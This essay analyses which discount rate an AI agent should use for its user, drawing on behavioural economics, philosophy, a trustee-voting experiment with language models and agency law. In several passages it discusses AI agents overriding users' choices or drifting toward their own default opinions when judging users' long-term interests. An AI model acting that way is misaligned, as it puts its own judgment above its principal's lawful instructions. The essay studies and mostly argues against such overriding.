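Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive the same kind of reversal for people who are perfectly patient but can't foresee the future clearly. These people judge a later reward by imagining it, which gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, and then combining that estimate with what they know about similar rewards. The noisier the estimate, the more they rely on this general knowledge.

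Suppose rewards of this kind are worth zero on average, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. People will then, on average, value a reward at its true worth multiplied by the hyperbolic factor 1/(1 + αt), where α is now the variance that each period of delay adds to the noise, divided by the variance in the true worth of such rewards. If α is 0.1 per week, a reward worth 100 that is ten weeks away seems worth about 50, although the person cares about it as much as if it came today.

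As the dates approach, the person sees the earlier reward clearly first and may switch to it. Yet people in this model don't want to bind themselves to their original choice, because their problem isn't self-control. Gabaix and Laibson compare them to a driver who hits a pothole because it looked small from a distance. The mistake isn't evidence that the driver disregarded damage a few seconds in the future.

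Gabaix and Laibson argue that discounting caused by poor foresight "does not have normative import", since it would disappear if people were fully informed. If so, an agent that forecasts better than the user would be justified in correcting for it. If a user skips pension contributions because they can't picture life at 70, an agent that can foresee what those contributions would pay for is helping the user get what they already want. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study by Liebman and Luttmer, who told older workers about the benefits of claiming Social Security later and found that early retirement was four percentage points lower a year later.

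The agent must be better than the user at forecasting what matters to the decision, though. It can project a pension balance in seconds, but it may know much less than the user about whether they will still enjoy hiking at 70. A simple check is to show the user the forecast. A user who was only short-sighted should then change their mind, so one who still wants the money now probably has another reason.

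If the user switches to the $100 because of present bias, an agent has some reason to prefer the earlier instruction. But if the user had poor foresight and switches because week 52 is now easier to picture, the later instruction is based on better information. The agent then achieves the best outcome by helping the user picture week 53 as well.

### Agents that hold users to a plan

Strotz's paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to bind him, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A commitment device similarly restricts a person's later choices by removing an option or penalizing it. Strotz's examples include Christmas clubs, savings plans with poor returns, and his own salary, which he chose to receive over twelve months instead of nine even though he "could use the interest". He thought actors who hired money managers were taking this wish to bind oneself to its logical conclusion.

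An AI agent could do some of this work for people who can't afford a manager. It could move money into a locked account on payday, or block purchases from a list of shops. In week 52, the user in the example values the early payment at 100 and waiting at 77, so a $25 penalty for early withdrawal would make them wait. A sophisticated user would pay up to $7 today for that arrangement, because it raises the value of their future payment from 70 to 77. A naive user would pay nothing, since they expect to wait anyway.

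The people who most need a commitment device may be the least likely to ask for one, because they don't foresee their own lapses. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat Christmas clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people do foresee them. But they also describe people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking yet predict they will have the willpower tomorrow, and they think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated about their future self-control.

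Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often, and attributed it to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose there is some chance that an emergency will make each dollar in week 52 worth two in week 53. A lock that can't be opened gains the user $10 if there is no emergency and costs them the equivalent of $90 if there is one, so it is worth having only if the chance of an emergency is below 10%. With the $25 penalty, the user can still withdraw the money and loses only the equivalent of $50 in an emergency, so the penalty is worth having if the chance is below about 17%. An agent that locks money away should therefore usually let the user withdraw it for a large penalty.

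A user's refusal of a lock on their future choices is poor evidence that they have no present bias, because they may be unaware of the bias or may value flexibility. Favoring the present also does not always create a need for a lock. Ericson and Laibson point out that it need not involve time inconsistency or a wish for commitment. The people in Gabaix and Laibson's model, who are patient but short-sighted, are an example.

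An agent also cannot reliably hold a user to an earlier choice by itself, because the user can tell it to stop, and the law generally lets principals withdraw their instructions. A bank or a shop has to enforce the commitment. But an agent can help by asking the user to choose early. In week 51, neither payment is immediate, so the user values the $110 at $77 and the other payment at $70, and chooses the $110 as before. Requiring a week's notice for large withdrawals would have the same effect without anyone having to overrule the user.

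Switching between the two sets of preferences can also cause trouble. As Chatterjee and Garrett recount, Heidhues and Kőszegi found that competing lenders will offer loans with good terms for early repayment and penalties for late repayment. Borrowers with present bias sign up for the good terms, then repay late and incur the penalties. An agent will lead its user to the same result if it follows the user's long-term preferences when choosing the loan and their short-term preferences when repayment is due. If the agent expects to allow late repayment, it should look for a loan on which late repayment is cheap.

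### Agents that change the user's patience

So far the agent has taken its user's patience as given, but the agent can also change that patience. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) studies AI systems that do this on purpose. One example is an app that encourages people to do their physical therapy by reminding them that it will get them back to a favorite sport. In the model, the person moves toward either a goal, such as finishing the exercises, or a distraction, such as watching TV. The AI can leave them alone or make them temporarily discount the future less.

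To know when to step in, the AI needs a model of how the person discounts. Moore and colleagues assume that people discount hyperbolically, with k in place of α. Planning with that curve takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut replaces it with an exponential factor of e^(−k) per step. This makes people look far too impatient, and the AI interrupts people who would have done their exercises anyway. If k is 0.25 per day, for example, the hyperbolic weight after ten days is 0.29, but the shortcut gives 0.08.

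Moore and colleagues derive a different fixed exponential factor. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an AI using it never misses an intervention the person needs and makes fewer unnecessary ones than an AI using the usual shortcut. When the AI also had to learn how its surroundings worked, this simple model did better than the correct hyperbolic one, which predicted people's values more accurately but led the AI to miss more needed interventions. The experiments used only simulated people, so they show how an AI might decide when to intervene but not whether a reminder makes anyone more patient.

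The model also assumes that the goal is worth more than any distraction and that a missed intervention is worse than an annoying one. These value judgments are fair for someone who downloaded an app to recover from an injury, but harder to defend for a banking app that treats a holiday as a distraction from the user's pension.

AI may also affect people's patience without anyone intending it. Li, Lin and colleagues (*Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, *Journal of Consumer Psychology*, 2025) report that people made more impatient choices when they believed an AI was advising them instead of a human. They attribute this to people associating AI with speed, which makes delays feel longer.

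In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a vacation, asked either a human specialist or a chatbot for advice, and waited 20 seconds for the reply. Before seeing it, they chose between a $30 rebate immediately and $35 in four weeks. Waiting earns about 17% in four weeks, yet people in the chatbot group were more likely to take the $30 than those in the human specialist group, and they said that four weeks felt further away.

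The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the AI was taking extra time to give better advice. In another experiment, it appeared after a 15-second wait but not when the answer came at once. It also disappeared when participants saw a calendar date, such as October 17, instead of "one month". A developer could easily make any of these changes.

"Impatience" may not describe all of the results, though. When participants chose between car loans, those with an AI adviser preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, which means giving up money now to be free of debt sooner. When they chose between food assistance programs, they preferred smaller weekly payments for fifteen weeks to larger ones for nine. A steeper discount rate would not normally produce either choice. More likely, the AI made periods of time feel longer, so that a longer debt seemed worse and a longer benefit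 seemed better.

The researchers also found that, in the third quarter of 2022, customers of LendingTree, a platform that uses an algorithm to select loan offers, chose shorter car loans than the industry average, after adjusting for credit scores. That fits the experiments, but people who compare loans online may simply care more about saving on interest.

If the effect holds up, it makes a user's discount rate harder to measure. A chatbot that pauses and then asks a user to choose between $2,000 now and $2,600 "in three years" may get a more impatient answer than a human adviser would, and the agent would then apply that answer for years. The rebate experiments used delays of about a month, so they don't show how large any error would be over three years. Giving the actual payment date is easy and may prevent the error.

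An agent that deliberately makes its user more patient creates a harder problem, because it changes the standard by which the user will judge it. Suppose the agent holds out for the $110 and sends encouraging messages all year, and in week 52 the user is happy to wait. The user's approval shows that the messages worked, but a marketing campaign for instant loans could get the user to approve of taking the $100 in the same way. To justify the messages, the agent's developer needs a reason to think more patience would be better for this user, and some idea of how much more.

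## Which rates can be defended as the right ones

For choices about money, economists would have the agent discount at the interest rate the user pays or earns, regardless of how patient the user is.

### Waiting and borrowing

Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930) describes a landowner who can use a plot for mining, farming or forestry. The mine pays $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it runs out. Farming pays $450 a year forever, and forestry pays nothing for two years before building up to $500 a year. At a market interest rate of 5%, the mine is worth $9,110 today, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820.

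Mining is better even for an owner who wants a steady income. The owner can lend out $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000 and smaller amounts in the following years, then live partly on the repayments as the mine runs down. This gives them $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than farming. Economists call this result Fisher separation. A person should first choose the option worth most today at the market rate, then borrow or lend to get the money when they want it, so their patience affects only the borrowing or lending.

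Suppose a user can borrow at 6% a year, continuously compounded. The $2,600 due in three years is then worth about $2,170 today, because a loan of that size would grow to $2,600 by the time the payment arrives. A user who wants cash now, even one who discounts at 30%, can choose the later payment, borrow $2,170 against it, and have $170 more today than if they had taken the $2,000.

Card debt at 24% reverses the answer, because at that rate the $2,600 is worth only about $1,270 today. If the user takes the $2,000 and pays off $2,000 of the debt, they will owe about $4,100 less in three years, which is more than the $2,600 they gave up. Even a $400 balance is enough to make the $2,000 the better choice if it would otherwise stay unpaid for three years and the user would put the remaining $1,600 in savings at 4%.

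Fisher's result holds only if people know exactly what each option will pay and can borrow or lend any amount, without risk, at a single interest rate. Fisher admits that this assumption is "a violent one". A person who owns only young forests and can't borrow against them may have to sell some or starve, even if the trees will be very valuable one day.

Almost nobody can borrow and save at the same rate. Puu and Ruiz, in *Investment decisions reconsidered*, recount that the economist Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that choosing the highest present value doesn't work when the two rates differ. But it often works for a single offer, as the table shows.

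| User's position | Rate that applies | Value today of $2,600 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has spare savings earning 4% | 4% | $2,306 | Wait, and spend savings if necessary |
| Can borrow at 6% | 6% | $2,172 | Wait, and borrow if necessary |
| Owes at least $2,000 on a card at 24% | 24% | $1,266 | Take $2,000 and pay down the card |
| Has no savings or debt, and can borrow only at 24% | The user's own | $1,266 to $2,306 | Wait only if the user discounts at less than 8.7% |

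Only the last user's patience affects the choice. For the others, the agent needs to know their savings and debts, which are easier to find out than their patience. It should also allow for risk, because a user who borrows against the $2,600 must repay the loan even if the payer goes bankrupt.

### Why patience is not a safe default

According to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), a person should wait as long as a reward is growing faster than they discount it, and collect it when the two rates become equal. This rule shows what is wrong with having an agent lean toward waiting when it knows nothing about a user's finances, as a developer might think it should.

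An account that starts empty and gains $100 a year is growing at 20% a year after five years and at 5% after 20. Someone who discounts at 10% should therefore cash it in after ten years, and a more patient person who discounts at 5% should do so after 20.

The discount rate in this rule includes the risk of never collecting the reward, so people who face many such risks are often right to take a smaller reward now. Callender makes a similar point about poverty, noting that Fisher accepted it could make impatience "partly rational". Callender also questions the experiments in which children could have one marshmallow now or a larger treat if they waited. The experimenter didn't tell the children how long the wait would be, so giving up could be a sensible response to uncertainty.

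But risk can't justify every high discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that the chance of dying accounts for rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as those that researchers measure. An agent's explanations can be checked in the same way. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, in the test by Fish and colleagues, it mentioned the risk of default. For that risk alone to justify the choice, the chance of default would have to be nearly 5%. An agent should act on such a risk only if it has evidence of one.

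Waiting can also be unpleasant in itself. Suppose a user discounts at 5% a year and has a $1,000 bill due in a year that causes them $75 worth of worry while it is unpaid. Tannira and Bettencourt's model implies that this user should pay at once, so an agent that held every bill until its due date would make them worse off. With only $25 worth of worry, the user should still pay later, but will seem to discount the bill less steeply than a gain of the same size. Researchers often find this difference between gains and losses.

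### Should people discount their own future?

Interest rates can't settle choices about health or free time, because neither can be saved in an account to earn interest. In such choices the discount rate applies to satisfaction itself, and several philosophers have argued that it should be zero. Henry Sidgwick, whom Callender quotes, wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his "feelings next minute", provided he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a "mere difference of location in time" is not a rational ground for caring more or less about something.

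Meghan Sullivan gave a more general version in 2018, which Greene quotes in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. She holds that a prudent person's preferences are "insensitive to arbitrary differences". If the date of a pleasure is in itself an arbitrary difference, then a pleasure in three years should count as much as an equally certain one today. Greene adds that people who discount satisfaction choose a worse life by their own reckoning. At 30% a year, for example, someone would give up ten good evenings in three years' time for slightly more than four this week.

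An agent can discount money without discounting satisfaction. Rawls allowed people to favor the near future because it is more certain, and to plan for changes in what they will be able to enjoy. An agent that followed Rawls would still take the $2,000 for a user with card debt at 24%, since that leaves the user with more to spend over their life. The argument doesn't support extreme thrift, because a discount factor above one, like the one implied by GPT-5.2's advice, favors later years of a life over earlier ones.

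One reply is that people change. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, plans and character, and that this connection can weaken over time. If a user will have little in common with their future self in 40 years, they may reasonably care less about that self. Callender notes that Arif Ahmed has defended discounting on similar grounds.

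Weakening connection to one's later self could justify a low discount rate over decades, but hardly a high one over a few years. To justify discounting satisfaction at 30% a year, a user would have to be only about 41% as connected to their self three years from now as to their present self. Connection also doesn't fade at a steady pace, so a 20-year-old might have more reason to discount the next decade than a 60-year-old. And if the later self is partly another person, taking from them is no longer entirely the user's own business. Parfit thought great imprudence could be morally wrong for this reason.

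Another reply, which goes back to David Hume, is that we can criticize preferences only when they conflict with each other. On this view, a user who prefers four evenings now to ten later has made no mistake. Callender also mentions a milder defense, that someone who can see the same opera this month or next needs no reason to pick this month if everything else is equal. That seems right for a tie, but it gives less support to someone who would pay to go sooner.

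Greene compares three positions on which ways of discounting satisfaction are rational. The table applies them to three users.

| Position | User who doesn't discount | User with a steady rate of 30% | User with present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time neutralists | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Most economists | Rational | Rational | Irrational |
| Permissive view | Rational | Rational | Rational |

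Greene thinks the economists' position is the hardest to defend. If different people can rationally discount at different rates, it is unclear why one person must always use the same rate. Greene argues that the real choice is between the other two positions and depends on whether we can ever criticize what someone wants.

That question is unlikely to be settled soon, so a developer who builds zero discounting into an agent is taking a side in the dispute. A user can choose zero discounting by asking the agent to treat all their future years equally. Without such a request, the philosophical case for zero seems too contested to justify overriding what the user wants.

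### Is a steady rate more rational?

The economists' position rests on Strotz's result that people who discount at a steady rate stick to their plans. Callender's main objection is that most experiments don't test whether people stick to their plans. They ask about several delays on a single day. He distinguishes three conditions, which a choice between $100 and $110 a week later can illustrate:

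- **Stationarity:** When asked today, the user makes the same choice whether the $100 would come today or in a year.
- **Consistency:** The user makes the same choice between two fixed dates whenever someone asks.
- **Invariance:** The user chooses between $100 today and $110 next week in the same way this year as next year.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A user who would take $100 today rather than wait for $110, but would wait if both payments were a year further off, violates stationarity but hasn't changed their mind. They will change it only if, when the year has passed, they choose the immediate $100, as they would today.

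Callender cites a 2017 study in rural Nigeria that tested all three conditions by questioning people twice. About 43% of participants violated consistency, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. Some who changed their minds had suffered an unexpected loss of income, which is a good reason to want money sooner. An agent that treated every reversal as present bias would misjudge users in that position.

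The usual argument against inconsistency is that others can exploit it, for instance by charging a person each time they switch. Callender replies that an exploiter would have to know when the person will switch and at what price, and most people never meet anyone who does. His reply is weaker for people who shop and borrow online. Companies may hold years of records about them, and an AI agent that copies their reversals would repeat them in a form that software can test with little effort.

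Callender also argues that people have no general duty to want what they used to want. Someone who buys a bright orange car only because they preferred one ten years ago seems odder than someone who has changed their mind. He adds that even a person with a steady discount rate can have regrets if the rate is steep enough for them to spend a fortune in one weekend.

Callender ends his attack with Rawls and Sidgwick, whose arguments he thinks could support invariance. They object to preferences based on time alone, but he doubts that anyone can separate these from everything that comes with time, such as aging and the approach of death, and a rule for people who never age would have little relevance to us.

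Greene replies that a bad reason is still bad when other reasons accompany it. If someone prefers a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give them food poisoning, the low price doesn't make the second reason sensible. Similarly, wanting a cookie partly because it comes sooner could be irrational even if there are other reasons to want it. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting*, also denies that the argument applies only to pure time preferences.

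Greene's reply works logically but doesn't help an agent much. Greene accepts that researchers can't currently prove how much of anyone's choice comes from nearness in time alone, and an agent with a few months of bank records has even less chance of doing so.

Callender has since offered what he considers a better argument for steady discounting, though he doesn't fully endorse it. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender 2023) derives the exponential curve from two kinds of neutrality about time, and a draft, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, explains the steps. If it shouldn't matter to you whether a date is in the future or the present, your ranking of two dated rewards shouldn't change as time passes, a condition called consistency. If the calendar date shouldn't matter in itself, your preferences should also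 satisfy invariance. Together these conditions imply stationarity and, with the standard assumptions about rational choice, exponential discounting.

The obvious objection is that dates do matter, as in Strotz's example of champagne on a birthday. Callender favors the philosopher Katie Steele's reply that birthday champagne is a different and better good than ordinary champagne, so the date needs no discount of its own. The objection that people's tastes can rationally change is harder to answer. Callender suggests that the case for exponential discounting may hold only when preferences are stable.

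This derivation doesn't determine how high the rate should be. To derive a rate of zero, Callender would need a stricter rule under which the length of a delay doesn't matter at all. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer it even if it came a hundred years later than the blue one. In *Indexical utility*, Spohn (2024) offers another argument for exponential discounting, so the question remains open.

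If these arguments succeed, they support removing a user's present bias but leaving their long-run rate alone, as does O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion. They do not justify an agent replacing a user's constant 30% discount rate with 5%.

### Is impatience a mistake?

Rizzo and Whitman, in *Present Bias and Time Preference*, argue against treating people's measured impatience as an error. They are replying to the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks any discounting of satisfaction is irrational. They object that no real measurement can exclude uncertainty, changing tastes or the chance of dying. They also doubt that people have a general rate for discounting satisfaction. People choose between particular things, such as a dinner with friends this week and a holiday next summer, and any rate only summarizes those choices.

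They also defend changes of mind. A person may want both to indulge and to save, and may still be working out how to balance the two. Someone who abandons a diet may have learned that it was harder than expected and that another plan would suit them better. If an outsider enforces the first plan, the person loses the chance to learn this.

A paternalist can answer that some reversals are too predictable to be learning. Caplan calls predictable changes of mind a strong sign of irrationality, and Rizzo and Whitman partly agree. They accept that someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same plan may be failing to learn, and they mention addiction as a possible example. An agent is better placed than a government to notice this, because it can see whether a particular user has abandoned the same savings plan six times.

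The paternalist also has a good case that a user is mistaken when their choice is worse at every discount rate, though the agent hardly needs to override them. A user who could safely borrow at 6% but takes the $2,000 is giving up $170 today, however impatient they are. The agent can explain the loan, and the user has every reason to agree. The disagreement is about users who understand the offer and still want the smaller payment. A high measured rate is not enough to justify overriding them, and six broken plans would be better evidence.

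Rizzo and Whitman were writing about economic theory and public policy. Their objections are less serious for an agent that the user has chosen and can overrule, but they become more serious if the agent corrects for impatience without telling the user.

### An AI that votes for people's long-term interests

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used political votes rather than money to test what happens when language models judge people's long-term interests. In political theory, a delegate decides as the people they represent would, while a trustee decides by their own judgment of those people's interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, telling his voters that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his industry.

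GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, including 39 Democrats and 36 Republicans. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic voted on behalf of every voter. The results cover ten contested policies, such as more immigration, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccinating schoolchildren. Each policy also had a version with roughly the opposite meaning.

As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One formula used exponential discounting over six periods of five years:

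U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for years 25 to 30. The other formula used only a short-term and a long-term score:

U = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. A higher α gives the long term more weight in the exponential formula but less in the simpler one. In the exponential formula, an α of 1 gives all 30 years equal weight, and an α of 0.5 is equivalent to a discount rate of about 14% a year. In the simpler formula, an α of 1 gives the long term no weight.

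One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. With these scores, the formula produces a yes vote whenever the long term gets more than half the weight.

### What the long-term weighting changed

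Weighting the long term mostly moved votes toward the experts' view on the five policies where experts agree. The models' average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, weighting the long term moved votes toward the view each model gave when asked for its own opinion. The table shows how often the votes matched that default view.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
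|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. Republican voters accounted for much of the change. Their votes on contested policies matched the models' default views 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. The match rate fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats and rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000.

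Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias, but both effects could come from the model drifting toward its own opinion. The models' default views almost always agreed with the experts on the five consensus policies, so a trustee that drifted this way would seem better informed on those policies and more biased on others. To test this explanation, researchers would need policies on which a model's default view is wrong but its estimates of people's interests are right.

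The weight on the future also can't explain all of the change. Another imaginary Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her family. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40, so yes wins with any weighting of the two. Her vote changed because GPT-4o was asked what would benefit her instead of what she would choose, which left out her belief in self-reliance.

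Some of the scores were unreliable too. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini supported allowing genetically modified food on behalf of all 100 voters, and also supported banning it on behalf of about 97 of them. Claude Haiku had a similar problem. The two larger models were more consistent, and current models may do better.

A low discount rate gives more weight to an AI agent's guesses about the distant future. Over 30 years, exponential discounting at 30% a year puts about 78% of the weight on the first five years, which a user can judge fairly well. A rate of zero puts only 17% there, and the other 83% depends on what the agent expects over the following 25 years. A developer who sets a low rate to make the agent more patient may not realize that it also gives the agent's guesses more influence.

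This matters less for the $2,600, because the offer specifies the later benefit. It matters more if a user asks whether to leave a job to retrain, because the model has to estimate how much the new career will be worth to them. Two agents with the same discount rate could give opposite advice because their models estimate the value of a degree differently.

Because the voters were imaginary, the experiment can't show whether either kind of agent served anyone well. Maria can't confirm that she would have voted no, or say ten years later that she was glad of a yes vote. The experiment also can't show whether people would accept a trustee if they knew how it worked. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing this with real people, and think any system that acts as a trustee should tell its users so.

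## What agency and trust law require

Human agents have always had to decide when to act. A broker decides whether to sell this week or next, and an assistant decides whether to book a flight now or wait for a better fare. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 2006. It does not set a discount rate, but several of its rules limit the rates an agent can use.

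### What a human agent owes the principal

Suppose the user's agent is a human assistant, who has to choose between $2,000 now and $2,600 in three years.

Section 8.01 of the Restatement sets out the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Section 8.02 bars agents from using their position to get benefits from third parties. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. An agent could also profit from the timing of a payment. If the company that owes the money offers the assistant $50 to settle early, the assistant breaches the duty by accepting, even if the principal would have wanted the $2,000 anyway.

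Instructions rarely cover everything, so section 2.02 lets agents act on a reasonable understanding of what the principal wants. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the section's official commentary, which tells the agent to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". This favors the revealed rate, because past choices are evidence of what the principal wants. An assistant who knows nothing about the principal's patience can still make a reasonable guess, perhaps from market interest rates. But they can't wait for the $2,600 merely because they would wait if the money were their own.

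Section 8.09 requires agents to follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority. If the principal asks for the $2,000, the assistant can argue for waiting but must then take the money. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who spends $150 on overnight delivery despite a $100 limit and has to cover the extra $50. An assistant that waited against instructions would probably have to make up the loss if the company went bankrupt.

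The duty of care in section 8.08 governs how an agent reaches a decision. Agents must show the care, competence and diligence normal for similar work, and those who claim special skills must meet the standard for people with those skills. An assistant who can see the principal's accounts but overlooks a card balance at 24% has probably fallen short, whichever payment they choose. Under section 8.11, which Kolt also discusses, agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want. An assistant who knows the principal could borrow safely at 6% should therefore explain how a loan would make the $2,600 the better choice.

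Finally, section 3.10 lets the principal withdraw the agent's authority by telling the agent, generally even if the principal promised not to. A user who planned to wait for $110 in week 53 but now wants $100 in week 52 can dismiss an agent that insists on the plan. But dismissal doesn't undo contracts the agent has already made with others, such as an agreement with a bank to lock savings away.

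| Rule | What it excludes | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (8.01, 8.02) | A rate chosen to benefit the agent or a third party | No particular rate |
| Reasonable understanding (2.02) | A rate the agent should know the principal would reject | The revealed rate |
| Obedience (8.09) | A rate that conflicts with a lawful instruction | Any rate the principal states |
| Care (8.08) | A rate applied without checking obvious facts | Interest rates, if the principal can borrow and save |
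| Revocation (3.10) | A rate the principal no longer accepts | The principal's latest wishes |

### Does loyalty settle the question?

One might expect loyalty to rule out the agent's and provider's own rates. It does seem to leave open the choice between the user's revealed rate and a normative one. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two legal models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, an agent follows the principal's directions, which favors the user's own rate. Under the best-interests model, the agent uses more discretion to serve the principal, which could allow a normative rate.

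The economic justification for these duties doesn't settle which discount rate to apply either. As Benthall and Shekman summarize it, the duties fill gaps in a contract with the terms both sides would have agreed to if negotiating cost nothing. Few users would agree to a rate chosen for the provider's profit, but some would want an agent that copies their choices and others would want one that protects them from their impulses.

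A model's default discount rate isn't necessarily disloyal. No one profits merely because GPT-5's choices fit a rate of 4.9%. If a provider uses that rate as its best guess about users it knows nothing about, any fault is a lack of care. The rate would be disloyal if the provider had chosen it to sell more of its own savings accounts.

Riedl and Desai discuss a harder case, in which nobody takes a bribe. A user wants a phonograph for under $500, and the agent passes over the cheapest seller because a more expensive one has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the model's training favored. They argue that a human who put their own values ahead of the principal's interests would fall short of the duty of loyalty. By the same reasoning, a model trained to admire thrift would be disloyal if it knowingly made a user wait for the $2,600 against their wishes, but not if it had misjudged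 those wishes.

The rules on interpretation, obedience and revocation all favor what the principal wants, which makes agency law as a whole less neutral than the duty of loyalty alone. An agent therefore has little room to apply a normative discount rate unless the principal asks for one or probably wouldn't object.

### Why trustees have more discretion

A trustee manages property for beneficiaries under terms set by the person who created the trust. The classic American case on how to invest that property is Harvard College v. Amory, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1830. John McLean had left $50,000 in trust. His widow was to receive the income for life, and the capital would then go to Harvard and a hospital.

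The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares lost value, and the two institutions complained. The court sided with the trustees. It held that they should invest as prudent people do with their own long-term savings, considering the likely income and the safety of the capital. The widow benefited from income now and Harvard from capital later, but the standard didn't depend on how patient either of them was.

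The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that many states have adopted, updated this standard using modern portfolio theory, a way of assessing investments by their effect on the risk and return of the whole portfolio. Benthall and Shekman say this reduces the trustee's job to earning the best return for the risk. A beneficiary who objects to certain companies on political grounds can't necessarily make the trustee sell them.

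This resembles Fisher's advice to choose the most valuable investment first and decide separately when to spend the money. Beneficiaries' patience still matters in practice, because many of them can't borrow against a trust. The 1994 act therefore requires trustees to consider needs for cash and regular income as well as growth. Trustees must also be impartial between beneficiaries, so they can't favor Harvard over the widow merely because they prefer long-term projects.

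Courts have disagreed about whether a beneficiary can be made to wait for an inheritance. In Saunders v. Vautier (1841), an English court let a young man have his at 21 although the will said 25. In Claflin v. Claflin (1889), a father had left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son asked for all of it after turning 21, and a Massachusetts court refused because the father was entitled to set the dates.

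Even in Massachusetts, the son had to wait because his father had owned the money and attached conditions to it. Most users of an AI agent earned the money it manages, and no one gave it to them on condition that they wait. Trust law therefore offers little support for an agent that delays a payment its user wants.

### How guardians choose

A court can appoint a guardian for someone who can't make their own decisions. A guardian using substituted judgment tries to decide as that person would have, while one using the best-interests standard decides what would be best for them. These standards correspond roughly to the delegate and the trustee in the voting experiment by Fulay and colleagues.

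In Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz (1977), a Massachusetts court applied substituted judgment to a trade-off between pain now and life later. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a profound intellectual disability and was dying of leukemia. Chemotherapy might have given him some extra months, but it would have caused immediate suffering that he couldn't understand. The court accepted that most people would choose treatment, but it approved withholding it because the decision had to reflect his own circumstances and probable wishes.

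Modern statutes mix the two standards. A 2017 model law for American states, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, requires guardians to decide as the person would, unless that would cause unreasonable harm. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses the best-interests standard but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings and values. Suppose a woman who has always spent freely on travel develops dementia. Under either law, her guardian should take that history into account before saving everything for her later care.

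Guardians have this power only because the other person lacks the capacity to decide. Under the 2005 act, an unwise decision isn't enough to show a lack of capacity. An agent therefore can't treat a user as needing a guardian merely because the user discounts at 30%.

### Keeping the user's goals but adding patience

Some proposals for fiduciary AI (AI systems that uphold duties of loyalty and care) would give an agent more discretion. Benthall and Shekman's checklist for designers includes the questions "Are future rewards discounted? By how much?" They warn that a rate fitted to someone's behavior may reflect the fitting method more than the person's values.

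They suggest that a fiduciary, as an adviser, could help by correcting inconsistent preferences. The system would learn what a user values while assuming one level of patience, then recommend options using the same values and greater patience. Suppose it infers that a trip this summer is worth 100 to the user and a new kitchen in three years is worth 150. If the user discounts at 30% a year, compounded continuously, the kitchen is worth 61 today, so the user chooses the trip. At 5%, the kitchen is worth 129, and the system would recommend it.

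Benthall and Shekman compare this to a financial adviser who encourages a client to think about the long term. They cite Julia Puaschunder as making the stronger claim that a data fiduciary may have a duty to correct people's inconsistencies, and to be more rational or even more patient than those people are.

A recommendation leaves the user free to take the trip, but a duty to be more patient could make the agent liable for booking what the user asked for. Such a duty conflicts with the rule on lawful instructions. It also overrides the user even if the agent is said to have the "same goals", because taking the trip this summer may be one of those goals. An agent that plans more patiently than its user may also pursue something the user never wanted, as Skalse and Abate's theorem implies.

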